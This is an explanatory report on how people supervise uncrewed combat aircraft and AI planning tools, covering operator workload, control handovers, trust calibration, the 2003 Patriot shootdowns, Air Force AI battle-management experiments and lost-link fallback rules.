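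Much of the work may have consisted of waiting. If an aircraft works alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, as in the earlier fan-out calculation, the operator handles about 103 interactions in four hours. These take about 34 minutes, and the operator spends the other three hours and 26 minutes watching. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* that attention drifts during long routine monitoring, while a rare hazard requires full attention immediately.

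Adding screens doesn't solve this, since an operator can look at only one at a time. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) describes how people miss a change on a display when their view of it is interrupted, even briefly. An operator who turns away to answer a colleague may not notice on turning back that an aircraft has disappeared from the map.

Text chat adds another stream of messages, which wait until someone reads them and leave a record that colleagues can check, whereas two people who speak at once on the radio may block each other. But an operator who follows five channels, each with one message a minute, and takes 4 seconds to read each message, spends a third of every minute on chat. An urgent message can also sit unread beneath routine ones. It makes sense to announce urgent news by voice and use chat for the details.

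The peak workload determines how many operators the centre needs. Suppose it supports three fighters, each with four uncrewed aircraft. While the pilots supervise, one operator can monitor all twelve. If all three pilots come under attack and hand their uncrewed aircraft back to the centre, each aircraft needs a seventh of an operator's time. The centre then needs 1.7 operators working without a pause, or three if none is to be busy more than 70% of the time. It would need four if each operator could manage only three aircraft, as Porat and colleagues found for operators who also had to work the cameras.

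When a centre has three or four people on duty, most of them will have little to do until the attack comes. They can take on other work if they can drop it at once. The centre also has to choose whether to divide operators by pilot or by task. An operator who always backs up the same pilot already knows the mission when that pilot needs help. If one person instead monitors fuel and radio links for every aircraft while another handles all the cameras, the centre needs fewer people during quiet hours, but a pilot handing back an aircraft has to deal with both operators.

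### Helping operators notice a change

Jei and colleagues tested software that alerts commanders to critical changes they haven't looked at. The 25 participants, students with mostly military training, each commanded three computer-simulated drone operators protecting a convoy. The simulated command centre had three 70-inch displays, a touchscreen table and an eye tracker at the main map. If the commander didn't look at a critical change, such as the loss of a drone, within 3 seconds, the software showed a message, changed a colour or made a box blink.

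Each participant did one session with the aid and one without, and the researchers interrupted each session twice with other work. They scored each session out of 100, with half the points for the convoy's remaining health. Scores were significantly higher with the aid, but only among people who had done the session without it first. Those who had the aid first did about equally well in both sessions.

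The aid may still help beginners despite this pattern. If the aid and practice each raised the score by a similar amount, people who got the aid second would gain from both, while for those who got it first the two effects would cancel out. The overall improvement is therefore fair evidence for the aid, though it comes from a small group and a score that nobody has validated as a measure of human performance.

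The evidence on speed is weaker. After an interruption, participants facing a complex decision typically took 7 seconds to act with the aid and 11 without it, but the difference wasn't significant. 88% said they hadn't noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues take this as a sign that the aid was unobtrusive and suggest that people may respond to cues without being aware of them, an idea that needs more testing. The eye tracker covered only the main map, and the researchers acknowledge that a visual cue can't help someone who is looking elsewhere.

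A cue the operator can feel might help in that case. Wang and colleagues asked 18 students and research staff at Cranfield University in Britain to monitor a simulated autonomous car or drone. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles closed in on it. Participants had camera views on three screens, a vest that vibrated at a point matching each vehicle's direction, or both. They rated their situation awareness and workload after every trial.

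| Vehicle | Information | Situation awareness | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Screens | 21.28 | 4.74 |
| Car | Vest | 23.69 | 4.64 |
| Car | Both | 25.45 | 4.81 |
| Drone | Screens | 15.98 | 5.44 |
| Drone | Vest | 21.52 | 5.53 |
| Drone | Both | 21.52 | 5.79 |

Monitoring the drone led to lower awareness and higher workload than monitoring the car. This is partly because other drones could come from 14 positions at three heights, while other cars could come from only eight positions on one level. The vest raised awareness without significantly changing workload.

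Replacing the screens on this evidence would be a mistake. People wearing the vest with the screens switched off rated their awareness of the drone's surroundings higher than people who could see the screens. They may have felt surer because a vibration is simpler than four camera pictures. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that linked this kind of rating more closely to confidence than to accurate knowledge. Their participants watched one vehicle at a time for well under a minute, so the study can't show how a vest would work for a mixed fleet or several hours into a shift.

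### Software that proposes a plan

After noticing a problem, a battle manager has to work out what the team could do about it. The US Air Force has tested software for this in a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams watch battle managers work, build a tool for one kind of decision, and improve it using the managers' comments.

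The first sprint, in April 2025, covered which actions were possible, allowed and desirable against something the team had found. US and Canadian battle managers worked through a simulated battle without help, then a similar one with the new tools. According to an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), average decision time fell sevenfold and the tools generated three times as many valid solutions. The machines made errors about as often as the humans. Practice may explain some of the gain, since the battle with the tools came second.

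The second sprint, that summer, tested software for matching weapons to targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* says the software responded in under 10 seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, and was about as accurate as they were. In one case, only 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, though according to the account a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%.

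Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the sprint, was more cautious. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said the software produced 10 options in about 8 seconds, while people produced 3 in 16 minutes, but not all of the software's options were viable. For example, it might choose an infrared-guided weapon when cloud would block the sensor. He blamed this partly on the short development time and expected a human to keep checking the options for the foreseeable future.

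Checking the software's solutions could use up much of the time it saves. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who took 15 seconds to judge each one would need 75 minutes for a single problem. The software would be more useful if it offered three good plans instead of 300 unsorted ones.

In the third sprint, in September 2025, the tools had to propose whole courses of action, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. They took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The organisers saw no hallucinations (outputs that the software makes up).

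These figures compare the best of several tools with typical human performance under conditions that did not suit the humans. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, described some of those conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting warship. Most participants knew air operations, and one had just two years' training. They had to absorb about 20 pages beforehand and often forgot parts. The company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could use them, which nobody will have time to do for each report during a battle.

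Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operations and that proposing a course of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If software had a 97% chance of getting each step right and nobody corrected its errors, the whole plan would be right about 67% of the time (0.97¹³), assuming the errors were independent.

In May 2026, the Air Force linked three of these steps, using tools from different companies behind a common interface. In Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint to Ensure*, one battle manager says that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now do five or six, though this is one participant's impression. Ohlund spoke of faster decisions in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, but the data analysis was still under way. After a later sprint, officials said that such tools free up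 operators' attention, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or errors.

None of this shows how the tools would perform in combat. The third sprint used unclassified stand-ins for real performance data, and people added the weather by hand because the simulation couldn't fully handle it. Nobody flew the plans against an enemy, so "viable" means only that a plan looked sound to the evaluators. The official accounts don't describe trials with jammed links or false reports from an opponent. Ohlund said the later work was moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios".

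The speed is still useful in a control centre. When Aircraft 2 leaves the southern half of the search area, software could suggest three ways to cover the gap, and an operator with several minutes to spare could choose one. The operator could then pass the plan to the pilot, or carry it out by taking over one of the aircraft.

### Passing control from one person to another

Control may change hands several times during a mission. A ground operator often launches the uncrewed aircraft, a fighter pilot directs it near the enemy, and the operator takes it back when the pilot is busy or the aircraft comes home. When pilots share a cockpit, one hands over control by saying "you have control" and the other answers "I have control". Two people hundreds of kilometres apart need a stricter procedure because neither can see what the other is doing.

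1. The current supervisor offers the aircraft to a named person. The offer changes nothing about who is responsible.
2. The current supervisor gives a state briefing, covering the aircraft's position, task, faults, nearby threats and any decision that is about to fall due.
3. The new supervisor repeats the most important points and accepts, or refuses.
4. The aircraft's software switches to the new supervisor and sends a confirmation to both people. The old supervisor remains responsible until then and keeps watching until the confirmation arrives.

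A pilot has to actively accept control of an aircraft before the handover takes effect. Silence may be enough to approve a small detour, but if control passed automatically at the end of a countdown, the new supervisor might not know they were responsible for the aircraft.

The software can enforce the rule of one responsible person by numbering each handover. If an operator holding number 6 hands control to the pilot, the pilot receives number 7, and the aircraft then rejects any order marked 6. This prevents an order delayed by a slow link from taking effect after control has changed.

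Numbering can't guarantee that both people know who is in charge, since the link may fail just before the last message arrives. A further message acknowledging the confirmation could also get lost, as could any message after that. The designer must therefore choose which misunderstanding is less harmful. Under the rule above, an operator who misses the confirmation keeps watching an aircraft that the pilot now controls. If the link is working, any order the operator sends comes back rejected, with the pilot's name on it. This wastes some of the operator's attention, but someone is still responsible for the aircraft.

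### How a handover goes wrong

Without rules for handing over control, an aircraft may end up with two controllers. Suppose the operator sends Aircraft 1 north to identify a vehicle while the pilot, who also believes they have control, sends it south. If the software always follows the latest order, the aircraft turns back and forth, and both people may think it is faulty.

An aircraft may also end up with no controller. This happens when the operator offers Aircraft 3 to the pilot and turns to other work, assuming that the pilot has accepted, when in fact the pilot has not answered. The aircraft then waits for approval that nobody is preparing to give if it is managed by consent, or carries out an unchecked plan if it is managed by exception.

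The hardest failure to notice is when the right person has control but is working from outdated information. If the pilot accepts control of Aircraft 2 based on a briefing that is 90 seconds old, the aircraft has since flown more than 22 kilometres, and a missile radar may have switched on. The pilot and the previous controller agree on who has control, and the aircraft responds to every command, so neither has a reason to look for an error.

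The display should therefore fill in position, fuel and threats from live data when an operator accepts control. The briefing can then cover what the data doesn't show, such as why the aircraft left its planned route.

### A handover in the reconnaissance example

The pilot has spent six minutes dealing with an enemy fighter while the control centre supervised Aircraft 2. The fighter has now left, and the operator offers to hand Aircraft 2 back. Aircraft 2 is flying east at 0.25 kilometres per second and will reach the end of its search leg in 90 seconds, when someone has to choose whether it turns north or south.

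The operator says, "Aircraft 2 is doing a radar search of the southern half. A new missile battery to the south was confirmed two minutes ago. Radar and navigation are good. The aircraft is due to turn at the end of this leg, but the direction hasn't been chosen. I suggest north." The pilot's display shows the route, the battery and the time left.

| Time | What happens | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
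| 0 s | The operator sends the offer | Operator |
| 5 s | The pilot notices it and asks for the briefing | Operator |
| 25 s | The briefing ends | Operator |
| 33 s | The pilot repeats "battery south, turn not chosen" and accepts | Operator |
| 35 s | The software switches control and both displays show the pilot's name | Pilot |
| 40 s | The pilot has checked the route, and the operator stops watching | Pilot |

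Aircraft 2 has flown 10 kilometres by the end, and the pilot has 50 seconds to choose the turn. A considered decision takes 22 seconds, so the handover fits. The general condition is:

time until the next decision > handover time + decision time

In this case the right-hand side is 40 + 22 = 62 seconds. With only 50 seconds left on the search leg, the pilot would have had 10 seconds to choose. The operator should therefore choose the turn before offering the aircraft.

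If the enemy fighter comes back after 15 seconds, the pilot can ignore the offer. The offer then lapses, and the operator, who is still responsible for Aircraft 2, chooses the turn. If control had passed when the operator sent the offer, Aircraft 2 would have neared the end of its leg while the pilot supervising it was busy fighting.

The pilot would need 160 seconds to take back all four aircraft one at a time. A joint briefing would be quicker, but the pilot doesn't have to take them all. Aircraft 4, which mostly relays messages, could stay with the centre. The centre could also keep doing the engine and fuel checks for every aircraft while the pilot directs the search, as long as both know who is responsible for each kind of decision.

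Handing control of aircraft to a ground operator is harder during an attack, because the pilot has no time for a 20-second briefing. An operator who has been following the mission does not need one. The pilot presses a button, the operator accepts, and the aircraft confirms the change, perhaps within 5 seconds. However, the centre must have that operator monitor the mission for hours, and they may never be needed.

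The pilot may be unable to press the button that offers control of an aircraft to the operator. A rule agreed before the flight should then allow the operator to take control without an offer, for example after two unanswered calls and 15 seconds of silence. The software should tell the pilot immediately, because a pilot who was only busy might otherwise keep planning around an aircraft that the operator now controls.

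## Keeping trust and attention matched to the aircraft's reliability

A supervisor with a clear display, enough time and undisputed control can still decide badly by trusting the aircraft too much or too little. Researchers call it misuse when a person relies on a machine that is wrong, and disuse when a person overrides or ignores one that is right. In the reconnaissance example, it is misuse if the pilot approves a strike on a fuel lorry because the software labelled it a missile launcher, and disuse if the pilot cancels a sound escape turn and so loses Aircraft 2. Trust calibration means matching a person's reliance on a machine to its actual reliability.

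*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) presents Okamura and Yamada's test for both errors. The test uses three probabilities: the machine's chance of doing the task correctly, the person's chance of doing so, and the person's estimate of the machine's chance.

over-trust: estimate of the machine > person's own chance > machine's actual chance

under-trust: estimate of the machine < person's own chance < machine's actual chance

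Suppose the pilot identifies vehicles correctly 85% of the time from a camera picture (these numbers are invented, like the rest of the example). In haze, the software on Aircraft 1 is right only 70% of the time. A pilot who thinks it is right 95% of the time will rely on it and make more mistakes than by judging from the picture. On a clear day, the software is right 97% of the time, and a pilot who thinks it is right only 80% of the time will override it and make more mistakes than by accepting its answers.

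By this test, a wrong estimate does no harm if it leads to the right choice. A pilot who estimates the clear-day software's reliability at 90% is seven points too low but still correctly relies on it. Exact figures therefore matter less to pilots than knowing the conditions, such as haze, in which they judge better than the machine. The test assumes that pilots must choose between their own judgment and the machine's. A supervisor with time to spare can also check the machine's evidence, and has to decide when that is worth doing.

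### Why monitoring gets worse as machines get better

A supervisor's checks reduce the team's errors by a simple formula:

errors left = wrong recommendations × (1 − share that the supervisor catches)

| Software and supervisor | Wrong per 1,000 recommendations | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older software, attentive supervisor | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Newer software, attentive supervisor | 20 | 90% | 2 |
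| Newer software, supervisor under time pressure | 20 | 30% | 14 |

With the newer software, 2% of recommendations are wrong. An attentive supervisor reduces this to 0.2%, but one under time pressure reduces it only to 1.4%. The team with the supervisor under time pressure makes more errors than the team with the older software, whose recommendations were wrong five times as often. The newer software reduces the team's errors only if the supervisor still catches more than half of its mistakes.

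Attention tends to fall because pilots rarely find an error when they check. The four reconnaissance aircraft send about 80 requests in 40 minutes. If 2% are wrong, the pilot has to judge 50 requests on average to find one error, which takes 12.5 minutes at 15 seconds each. If the manufacturer cuts the error rate to 0.1%, finding one takes more than four hours of checking on average, and most flights will contain no errors. A busy pilot who starts to skim is reacting sensibly to experience, so an instruction to stay alert is unlikely to help much.

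John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he observes that a long run of successes makes operators complacent, and that those who no longer do the task themselves lose practice and are slower to notice a fault and step in. In *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations*, Anania, Atkinson and colleagues (2020) cite Bainbridge's 1983 warning that people have to take over just when a problem exceeds the machine's abilities, using skills the machine has left them little chance to practise.

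More suspicion can also lead a supervisor to reject correct recommendations. Suppose the attentive supervisor catches 18 of the 20 wrong recommendations but also rejects 5% of the 980 correct ones. That adds 49 mistakes, so the team makes 51 in total, compared with 20 if it had no supervisor. Whether the supervision is still worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Refusing 49 good detours to prevent 18 bad ones would not be worthwhile, but missing 49 correct strikes to prevent 18 on the wrong vehicles might be.

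### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Humans were supervising both times that American Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery began to track it. The battery's crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw on their screen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired, killing both of the Tornado's crew.

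The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, according to the official summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). That is much longer than the 15 seconds Cummings, Bruni and colleagues gave for a Patriot veto, and nearly three times what the pilot in the example needs for a considered decision. Judged by a time budget alone, this decision would have seemed suitable for a human.

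The crew had no reason to doubt the symbol. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them little about false alarms. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. They had only one of the two sets of identification codes, and the Tornado's transponder, which should have answered queries in that set, had a fault that the Tornado's crew didn't know about. The inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

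US Central Command found that the crew had followed procedures and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This fits the British findings, since the misuse resulted from the crew doing what the Army had taught them to do.

According to Hawley, commanders then tried to add a check. They left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Later in the invasion, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But because the batteries' software was in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed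 the pilot.

*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that military investigators attributed the shootdown to the operators of two Patriot batteries. An Army board also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, arguing that there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, and his view is more useful to a designer. The director either didn't know or didn't remember which mode the batteries were in, and an order that sounded like an instruction to prepare removed the last barrier to firing.

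The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, pointed to the large number of friendly aircraft. Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would have been false. A crew told only that the software was right about 99.99% of friendly flights would trust its alarms far too much.

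Trust then gave way to distrust. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled the batteries' operations, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley writes that there was often too little time to get that approval when a ballistic missile was incoming, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. The system had probably stopped all nine missiles it engaged. If Iraq had fired more, leaving Patriot unused might also have killed people.

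The Army favored manual control, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), and the Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control. Hawley had warned against the automatic mode as early as 1992, but he still thinks it is necessary against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm human operators. He objects that the Army used it around many friendly aircraft, with crews who didn't know when to doubt it.

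### Measuring trust in a dogfight

In two University of Iowa experiments, pilots in real aircraft did another task while software appeared to fly them through a dogfight. Real flight matters because a pilot in a simulator knows that a software error can't hurt anyone.

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, wanted to measure trust as it changed instead of asking about it afterwards. In an experiment with nine pilots and nine combat scenarios, the researchers recorded when pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they cross-checked it and how hard they were working mentally. These measures agreed with conventional questionnaires. The researchers did not determine whether the pilots trusted the autonomy too much, too little or about right, which would also require knowing how well the autonomy was flying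 at each moment.

A pilot can do other work during a fight only when they have capacity to spare. Thompson's Iowa thesis, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (2022), therefore examined how workload varies with factors such as the distance between the two aircraft and their relative positions.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, January 2026) tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention between monitoring the autonomy and doing other tasks. Pilots flew live combat manoeuvres while simulated autonomous agents seemed to be in control, and did tasks related to the fight both with and without the system. The researchers measured gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system, the pilots performed better overall, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower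 workload.

This is promising, because a system that made pilots watch the autonomy more closely could easily have hurt their other work. But higher trust is an improvement only if pilots trusted the autonomy too little before. A pilot who trusts it more and works less may have better-calibrated trust or may be complacent, and we can tell which only when the autonomy makes a mistake. The pilots were also sitting in the aircraft they were monitoring. Someone who supervises an uncrewed aircraft from another cockpit is in less danger from its mistakes and may check it less.

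### When the confidence scores are wrong

Pilots who direct uncrewed aircraft may form their opinion of the software early and then change it too slowly. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested 28 people in an F-16 simulator, half experienced military pilots and half with almost no flying experience. Each used a tablet to direct four CCAs against enemy air defences in four missions of up to 15 minutes.

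Each mission contained five possible targets, some of them decoys. The software combined the CCAs' sensor data into a confidence score for each target, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could open the data from individual aircraft to check a score. After each decision they learned whether they had been right, and they rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout. The researchers secretly controlled which scores were correct.

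The last column of this table gives a hypothetical average rating for each mission, calculated as if participants had rated their trust at 4 after every correct score and at 2 after every wrong one.

| Mission | First three scores | Last two scores | Average if trust followed every score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Correct | 2.8 |
| 2 | Correct | Correct | 4.0 |
| 3 | Correct | Wrong | 3.2 |
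| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | 2.0 |

Trust ratings differed significantly between Missions 1 and 3, which would have had the most similar ratings if trust had followed the scores in this way. Ratings did not differ significantly between Missions 2 and 3 or between Missions 1 and 4. The two missions that began well averaged 3.82, and the two that began badly averaged 2.37. Scielzo and Lin conclude that the first few recommendations anchored trust and that later changes in accuracy hardly affected it. Trust seemed to reset with each new mission.

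Five scores per mission are too few to show how long an early impression would last. But the participants soon learned the truth about every target, which a pilot in combat usually doesn't. The pattern in Mission 3 is the main concern. In the reconnaissance example, Aircraft 2 might report vehicles correctly for 20 minutes before jamming shifts its position, and by then the pilot has good reason to trust its reports.

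Participants followed the recommendations less often, and identified fewer targets correctly, in missions where the recommendations were wrong throughout or started badly. Being able to check the data did not fully protect them from wrong recommendations. People who rated the CCAs as more trustworthy in a questionnaire also identified more targets correctly (a correlation of 0.41), but this doesn't show that trust improves performance, because correct scores would raise both.

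The pilots were slightly more inclined than the novices to trust technology in general, scoring 3.96 on a five-point scale against the novices' 3.58. They were also 17 years older on average, so their profession may not explain the difference. Still, it would be unwise to assume that military pilots are naturally sceptical of technology.

### One faulty aircraft among four

A fault in one aircraft may also lower a pilot's trust in the others. Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, describe one theory in which people judge each machine by its own record and another in which one machine's mistake lowers trust in all of them. Keller and Rice observed the second effect in a 2009 experiment. A pilot who reacted this way might stop using three reliable aircraft because a fourth had malfunctioned.

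The primary paper on fighter pilots is *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, by Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory, Mator and three others. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots monitored four CCAs in a cockpit simulator through six scenarios, and in four of the scenarios one aircraft showed a fault. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one CCA to attack an important ground target. According to Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, trust in the three sound aircraft did not fall significantly. The faulty aircraft did increase the pilots' workload.

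The result is reassuring about one kind of disuse, because experienced pilots can apparently find fault with one aircraft without distrusting the others, which students in earlier laboratory work often could not do. But 13 people are too few to rule out a modest effect, and Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to replicate the finding.

The experiment is much less reassuring about misuse. The faulty aircraft lagged behind in formation, in plain view, and then corrected itself. If the pilot didn't report the lag within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. The experiment therefore tested what pilots do once they know which aircraft is faulty. It didn't test whether they would notice a fault that doesn't show in how the aircraft flies, such as when it holds formation perfectly but reports every vehicle two kilometres out of place.

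After one of the four aircraft fails, a pilot who trusts the other three as much as before may be trusting them too much. Suppose half of such failures come from damage to a single aircraft and half from a software defect that all four share, and that the shared defect shows up in any one aircraft on 40% of flights. Each of the other three then has at least a 20% chance of failing too.

The experiment gave the aircraft two type names, Snake and Lion. A pilot might reasonably have worried more about aircraft of the same type as the faulty one, but the names made no apparent difference. Lyons thought the scenario might not have given pilots enough reason to care about type. In service, someone has to tell pilots whether other aircraft are likely to have the same fault, because they can't work it out from the cockpit.

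### Displaying the software's confidence

Earlier experiments give some support for showing people how confident the software is. In one by McGuirl and Sarter, as summarised by Taylor, people calibrated their trust better when given a continuously updated confidence level than when given a single figure for overall reliability. Okamura and Yamada found in an experiment that each of four kinds of warning about trust worked better than no warning, and they advise giving such warnings only when a person's trust clearly needs correcting.

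Taylor's team built displays for pilots whose aircraft would fight under software control. One display showed the software's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. The team found this figure hard to calculate, and it was useful only if it was reliable. Another display showed whether the aircraft was attacking, defending or neither. Pilots found it useful, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was defending.

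A confidence score gives the pilot one more thing to judge whether to trust, however well the cockpit presents it. The F-16 study is the clearest warning, because the scores themselves were wrong. Software can be most misleading when it detects nothing wrong, as when jamming shifts an aircraft's position without raising an alarm. Confidence displays are useful for problems the software can detect, such as a blurred picture, but can't reveal those it misses.

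### Deliberate failures and joint practice

Before 2003, Patriot training emphasised drills that crews could learn by rote. Hawley wants crews to face difficult cases in which the system is wrong and they have to find out why. The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses, and instructors teach crews how to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley reports that crews still make the same kinds of mistake when tests of new software depart from the script. He blames short courses and frequent job changes, which keep operators from becoming experts. This evidence comes from one system and lacks a controlled comparison, but it suggests that adding a few exercises is not enough.

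Training with deliberate failures can also measure how many errors a supervisor catches. At an error rate of 2%, a realistic 40-minute session contains only one or two errors. Planting four in each of five sessions gives 20. A pilot who catches 18 of them probably has a true catch rate between 70% and 99%, while the rate for one who catches 6 is probably between 12% and 54%. Twenty errors are enough to distinguish the attentive supervisor in the earlier table from the one under pressure.

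A simulator should also record how trainees respond to correct recommendations. Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, distinguish between accepting a recommendation without reading it, checking it first, and rejecting it. A trainee who rejects every recommendation would catch all 20 planted errors but still be a poor supervisor. Instructors should tell trainees that the session contains more errors than a real flight would, or they may learn to distrust reliable software. Given the F-16 results, some of the errors should come late in a session, after the software has performed well.

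Crews also learn about autonomy by flying with it many times. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) covers some 200 hours of tests of a small two-seat aircraft that could fly itself. Two pilots and three engineers reviewed videos and flight data, then estimated how much they had trusted the autonomy at each stage and how much trust they had needed to leave it alone. The trust they needed rose with the risk. During take-off, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that turned the autonomy off. In cruise, trust grew slowly as the autonomy kept flying more precisely than the pilot.

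Even after practice, the pilots kept some unjustified preferences for manual control. They sometimes took over on the ground because the software drove more gently than they would have, although nothing was wrong with its driving. They also preferred to fly violent test manoeuvres themselves, even though they knew the software had finer control.

The evidence that joint practice calibrates trust is weak. Five people who had conducted the tests judged their own trust afterwards, and most of the researchers worked for Ribbit, the company developing the autonomy. Hundreds of good flights can also produce the complacency that Hawley describes. Pilots learn from practice what normal behaviour looks like, but they still need deliberate failures to learn to recognise abnormal behaviour.

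### Independent checks

An independent check can help even when the supervisor is too busy to pay attention. In the earlier table, the supervisor under time pressure left 14 errors per 1,000 recommendations. A second system that catches 90% of these would leave 1.4. But if half of the errors come from data that both systems use, the second system can catch only 45% of the total, leaving 7.7.

The evidence for such checks comes mainly from accidents that happened without them. The British inquiry thought the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado if they had known more about the wider situation. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, radar aircraft and warships were far from sharing data in the way people assumed. Both are informed judgements about what might have happened. The second look before the F/A-18 shootdown shows that adding a person is not enough,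 since the director saw the same false missile that the software had detected.

A check also needs a safe fallback for when it fails. The Tornado's lack of a transponder reply was taken as a sign that it was hostile, although the Patriot crew had no way to tell an enemy missile from a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended confirming by radio after every take-off that the transponder worked, and making the cockpit warning cover every type of transponder failure.

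In the reconnaissance example, a useful check on the suspected launcher would use different evidence. Running Aircraft 1's pictures through the same software on Aircraft 4 would repeat the mistake, whereas the radar on Aircraft 2 may show that the vehicle is the wrong shape. The operator in the control centre could also examine the original picture before seeing the software's label. The vehicle is due to stay for ten minutes, which leaves enough time. If the radar is jammed and the picture is unclear, the vehicle remains unidentified, and the pilot should treat that as a reason to wait.

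## Limiting and testing what the aircraft does on its own

A supervisor can check a doubtful vehicle only if the aircraft's message gets through and there is time to answer it. But the link may fail, an enemy may jam it, the decision may be needed within seconds, or the pilot may be busy trying to survive. The aircraft then acts on instructions it already has. People have to choose those instructions beforehand, limit what the software can do with them, and test the result before relying on it.

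### Choosing a fallback

An aircraft's software must first identify the problem. If the link works but nobody answers, the pilot is probably busy, and the control centre can take over under the rule agreed before the flight. If no signal arrives, the aircraft has lost its link. Jamming of satellite navigation is harder to detect because the link may still work.

A traditional aircraft that loses contact with its pilot follows a fixed set of approved actions, according to *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026), an essay by Major Greg Search, the first US Air Force pilot to operate a CCA. For the reconnaissance team, whose details are still invented, the choices look like this:

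| Fallback | What it preserves | Main risk over the defended area |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The aircraft | The enemy can end the search just by jamming the link |
| Hold | The chance to resume quickly | The aircraft burns fuel and circles where missiles may reach it |
| Continue the task | The search | The aircraft follows old orders, and nobody can warn it of a new threat |
| Continue without weapons | The search, with no unapproved attack | As above, and a launcher may escape |

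Returning as soon as the link drops would waste much of the mission. If the link comes back after two minutes, Aircraft 2 has flown 30 kilometres towards home and needs another two minutes to get back to its search. Continuing the search indefinitely is no better, because the pilot may have been about to call the aircraft away.

A sensible rule therefore changes with time. Aircraft 2 could stay on its search leg for the first 30 seconds, covering 7.5 kilometres, then circle out of range of every known missile battery. After three minutes it could resume the search using its stored plan, record what it finds and meet the fighter at a fixed time.

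The same rule would suit Aircraft 3 badly. Its warnings are worthless if nobody receives them, whereas a radar recording is still useful an hour later, so Aircraft 3 should fly back towards the fighter until the link returns. Aircraft 4 should do the same, because its missiles need a human's authorisation and its relay works only when it is in contact with others. Each aircraft also needs its own height for the journey, because a jammer that cuts all four links could otherwise cause them to reach the same point at the same time.

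An unsigned article by Airspace Watch (2025) argues that fallbacks should be simple, predictable and identical across manufacturers, so that pilots who change aircraft do not have to relearn them. The source is weak, but the argument is good because a pilot who has lost contact with Aircraft 2 can still plan around it if they know where it will be three minutes later.

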